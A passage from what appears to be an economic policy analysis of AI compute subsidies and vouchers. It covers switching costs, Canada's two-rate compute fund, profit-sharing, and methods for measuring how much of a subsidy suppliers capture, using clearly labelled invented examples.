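Letting firms use their credits with any provider does little good if moving is expensive. Suppose a provider's price rise would cost a firm €20,000 a year, and moving its data and software to a rival would cost €15,000 once. Without a subsidy, moving pays for itself in nine months. If the government refunds half of the firm's compute bill but none of its moving costs, staying costs the firm only an extra €10,000 a year, so moving takes 18 months to pay for itself. A subsidy that excludes moving costs can therefore give the existing provider more market power. If the government also refunds half of the moving costs, moving again pays for itself in nine months.

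In *Understanding market concentration in the AI supply chain*, Narechania recommends interconnection and interoperability standards to reduce switching costs. Such standards could also help unsubsidised customers, but one country's voucher programme is unlikely to be large enough to impose them on global cloud companies.

Credits should also cover the cost of running open-weight models, not just the fees that closed developers charge. A firm that uses an open model can change cloud providers without adapting its software to a different model. Many firms could build on existing open models. Xu and colleagues cite a count by Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. However, firms would still need GPUs and staff who can run the models. During a GPU shortage, open models would limit what model developers can charge, but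 not what GPU owners can.

### Training, data and public computing

Paying for training or data preparation sends the money to suppliers in less concentrated markets. It may also make compute subsidies more useful. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, a compute subsidy can be cost-effective only if the compute coefficient plus twice the data-preparation coefficient is below a threshold, which was about 1.87 in the earlier example. If the compute coefficient is 0.8 and the data-preparation coefficient is 0.6, this weighted sum is 2.0. Lowering the data-preparation coefficient by 0.1 reduces the sum to 1.8, which is below the threshold, but lowering the compute coefficient by the same amount reduces it only to 1.9, which is still above.

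The training must also be something firms want but would not have bought without the subsidy. The UK's upskilling fund had £7.4 million to spend but awarded only £381,096, or about £2,100 for each of the 181 firms that claimed. Ipsos found that many of the firms it reached had already committed to AI training. Training can also strengthen a supplier's position if it teaches staff to use only that supplier's products.

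Public cloud services add supply, and Narechania argues that they can also provide a baseline for fair prices. A commercial provider has to compete with that baseline only if the public site has spare capacity, but publishing the site's costs would still help officials set a ceiling or judge a bid. Officials need to interpret these figures carefully because the hourly cost depends on how much the equipment is used. If a GPU and its share of the equipment cost €40,000 and last four years, each hour of use costs about €1.43 when the machine is busy 80% of the time and €2.28 when it is busy half the time, excluding power and staff.

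Canada originally planned to spend more on public computing infrastructure than on the AI Compute Access Fund, which helps small firms with their computing bills. The Government of Canada's *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity* (2024) allotted up to C$1 billion to the infrastructure, more than three times the fund's original budget. One drawback of public infrastructure is that it costs a lot before anyone uses it.

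### Profit-sharing

If a programme cannot prevent suppliers from capturing the subsidy, it can try to recover some of the money later, as the CHIPS Act's original grants did. A compute programme could ask providers to return part of any revenue from prices above an agreed level. Revenue is easier to check than profit, which an integrated company can shift to another division by changing its internal prices.

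*Canada's AI strategy looks to shift government from startup supporter to stakeholder* (Scott, 2026) describes Canada's plan for a C$500 million fund to buy stakes in promising Canadian AI firms. If those firms grow because of public support, taxpayers share in the gain. But the fund would not recover money captured by a foreign chip company unless the government had a claim on that company's profits. As with Intel, owning part of a supplier would also give the government a financial interest in high prices.

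### Canada's two rates

Canada combines a percentage subsidy with a restricted list, using rates of 80% and 50%. Canadian subsidiaries of foreign companies now qualify only for the 50% rate (McIntyre, 2026, *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*).

The government favours Canadian-owned providers partly because it wants the country to keep control over important computing services, and price comparisons don't measure the value of that control. It also hopes that steady demand will persuade private investors to build domestic capacity. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) makes a related argument for the United States, that more competition among compute providers could support a wider range of AI companies and products. A small cloud company may need a few guaranteed customers before it can borrow to expand, and it may later become a serious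 rival to the largest clouds.

The cost depends on what the favoured providers charge. In this invented example, a foreign-owned provider charges C$3 per GPU-hour and a Canadian-owned one charges C$4.50.

| Per GPU-hour | Foreign-owned provider | Canadian-owned provider | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | C$3.00 | C$4.50 | C$1.50 |
| Government pays | C$1.50 | C$3.60 | C$2.10 |
| Firm pays | C$1.50 | C$0.90 | −C$0.60 |

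Of the extra C$2.10 the government pays, the firm gains 60 cents and the Canadian-owned provider receives C$1.50 more than its rival. Some of that C$1.50 may cover the higher costs of a small data centre, and some may go to a foreign chip company if it has raised its prices. Only the rest is extra profit for the Canadian owners. If few providers meet the ownership rules and all of them are nearly full, the price could rise further.

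A fixed bonus would offer the same initial support but protect high prices less. Suppose the government paid 50% of every bill plus 90 cents an hour for using a Canadian-owned provider. At a price of C$3, the firm would pay 60 cents, as it would with the 80% rate. But the firm would prefer the foreign-owned provider once the Canadian-owned one charged more than C$4.80, compared with C$7.50 under the 80% rate. However, officials would have to set a bonus for each type of chip.

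The government could also use its choice of applicants to hold down prices. BetaKit reports that demand for the fund far exceeded its original C$300 million. ISED's first-phase guide listed market potential and benefits to Canada among its selection factors, but not the price the applicant had agreed to pay for compute. Adding that price as a factor would reward firms that bargained well, although it could favour firms that chose cheap compute over suitable compute.

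### Collecting the evidence

Suppliers may raise their prices as soon as they hear about a subsidy. To check who gained, evaluators therefore need invoices from before the announcement as well as before the first payment. They should record the type of chip or software, the quantity, the contract length, and any discounts, credits or extra fees.

Taxes can also affect how much a firm saves. Some firms in the Help to Grow: Digital scheme complained that vendors charged value-added tax (VAT) on the full price instead of the discounted one. With 20% VAT on the full price, software priced at £10,000 costs £12,000 without a voucher and £7,000 with a £5,000 voucher, so a firm that cannot reclaim VAT saves 42% instead of 50%.

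ISED may already have useful records. Contracts and invoices from first-phase applicants, including those ISED later rejected, could show the prices firms agreed to before any support. Recipients' claims could show what they later paid. Evaluators would still need some invoices from firms that never applied.

### Finding a fair comparison

Comparing eligible and ineligible customers of the same provider can show whether it charges subsidised firms more, but not whether it has raised its price for everybody. To detect a general increase, evaluators also need prices from providers or countries that the programme is unlikely to affect. They should check that prices in the affected and unaffected groups moved together before the announcement, as researchers did for Medicare Advantage.

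Changes in subsidy rules can provide natural comparisons. When Canada replaced its earlier two-thirds rate, support rose for Canadian-owned providers and fell for foreign-owned ones with data centres in Canada. If Canadian-owned providers then raise their prices relative to the others, the new rates may be the cause. The global list price of a large American cloud provider would be a useful benchmark because the Canadian fund is too small to affect it much. Evaluators would still need to allow for chip costs, which may rise faster for small providers with less bargaining power.

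The fund's first call under the new rates covers only health and life sciences, so firms in other fields could serve as a comparison until the fund opens to them. The OECD's *Suggested policy measures for the United Kingdom* includes introducing voucher schemes in stages, which would allow similar comparisons. Trachtman suggests shrinking a subsidy gradually to help buyers adjust. This would also let evaluators see whether list prices fall as support does.

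Eligibility thresholds can also help show who gained. An evaluator could compare firms just below Canada's limit of 500 employees with firms just above it. In Luxembourg, an unusual number of quotes just over €3,000 would suggest that some providers had raised their prices to reach the minimum.

A large set of invoices may contain little independent evidence. If 10,000 invoices come from four eligible providers, they may reflect only four pricing decisions. Evaluators should therefore account for the small number of providers when they estimate uncertainty, or the results will look much more certain than they are.

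### A worked example with falling prices

Suppose a programme pays €0.40 towards each GPU-hour from eligible providers. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Before the subsidy | One year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible providers' list price | €2.00 | €1.70 | −15% |
| Comparison providers' list price | €1.80 | €1.35 | −25% |
| Expected price at eligible providers without the subsidy | €2.00 | €1.50 | −25% |
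| Price recipients pay after the subsidy | €2.00 | €1.30 | −35% |

Recipients pay €0.70 less than they did a year earlier, which is more than the whole subsidy. But without the subsidy they would have paid €1.50, so it saves them only €0.20. The pass-through rate is 50%, and the eligible providers have captured the other half of the subsidy even though their list price has fallen.

The result depends on how prices would have changed without the programme. If they had fallen by the same number of cents in both groups instead of the same percentage, the expected price would be €1.55 and the pass-through rate 63%. An evaluator should report the pass-through rate under both assumptions unless earlier price changes show which one fits better.

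Quality can matter just as much. Suppose tests show that eligible providers' machines do 5% less work per hour than they would have without the subsidy. A firm then needs about 1.05 hours to do an hour's worth of work, which costs €1.37. It saves €0.13 while the government pays €0.42, so the pass-through rate falls from 50% to 31%.

The next step is to measure how many purchases the subsidy added. Ignoring the quality problem, suppose recipients buy 1 million hours and the comparison suggests that they would have bought 900,000 anyway. The government then spends €400,000 to add 100,000 hours, or €4 for each additional hour, which is more than twice the list price.

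Finally, the evaluator should look at customers who got no subsidy. If they buy 500,000 hours from the eligible providers at the same list price, they pay €100,000 more than expected, which is more than half of the roughly €190,000 that recipients gain.

### What existing evaluations have measured

No published evaluation of an AI voucher or compute programme appears to have measured the effect on suppliers' prices. The table shows what some evaluations and reviews covered instead. Help to Grow: Digital was for ordinary business software, but it is similar enough to an AI voucher to be a useful comparison.

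| Programme | What evaluators measured |
|---|---|
| Korea's AI vouchers | Employment, sales and productivity |
| UK Help to Grow: Digital | Uptake, satisfaction and early benefits |
| UK Flexible AI Upskilling Fund | Applications, claims and expected benefits |
| London's Grow with AI | Steps towards adopting AI |
| Luxembourg's AI packages | Satisfaction and savings in each project |

Korea has the strongest evidence of benefits to firms. The OECD reports that researchers at the Gyeonggi Research Institute compared AI voucher recipients with other firms over several years. Recipients' sales grew by about 30% relative to the other firms, and their employment by about 6 percentage points. Firms that apply for vouchers may already be more innovative, and the comparison might not fully account for this. Even if the vouchers caused all of the growth, suppliers could have charged more because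 of them.

Small programmes have made careful evaluation difficult in the UK. The government planned a randomised trial of the upskilling fund but dropped it because too few firms applied. It also abandoned a planned long-term evaluation of Help to Grow: Digital when the scheme closed early. *Lessons from the implementation and evaluation of the Greater London Authority* (Valero, Riom and Oliveira Cunha) describes a trial that offered some shops and hospitality businesses a voucher and individual support. These firms did more to adopt AI than firms that received only written information, but so did firms invited to events, and the sample was too small for a reliable statistical comparison.

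The evidence on additional purchases is also weak. Only 25% of respondents to a follow-up survey on Help to Grow: Digital said they would have bought the software without a voucher. If that were accurate, each additional purchase would have cost the government about a third more than the average voucher. But the survey had a response rate of 9%, and 15 of 17 firms interviewed said they had joined because they wanted a particular product. In its guide to technology vouchers, the European Commission's research centre, the JRC, recommends using a comparison group to measure what a scheme adds. This would be more reliable than asking recipients what they might have done.

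Korea may already have the information it needs to measure prices, because its voucher platform manages supplier registration, funding agreements and project monitoring. The scheme's annual budget fell from ₩98 billion in 2022 to ₩27.6 billion in 2025. Researchers could check whether suppliers that had relied heavily on vouchers cut their prices more than other suppliers as the budget fell. They would need to compare similar projects, because the scheme's rules changed and AI products improved over the same period.
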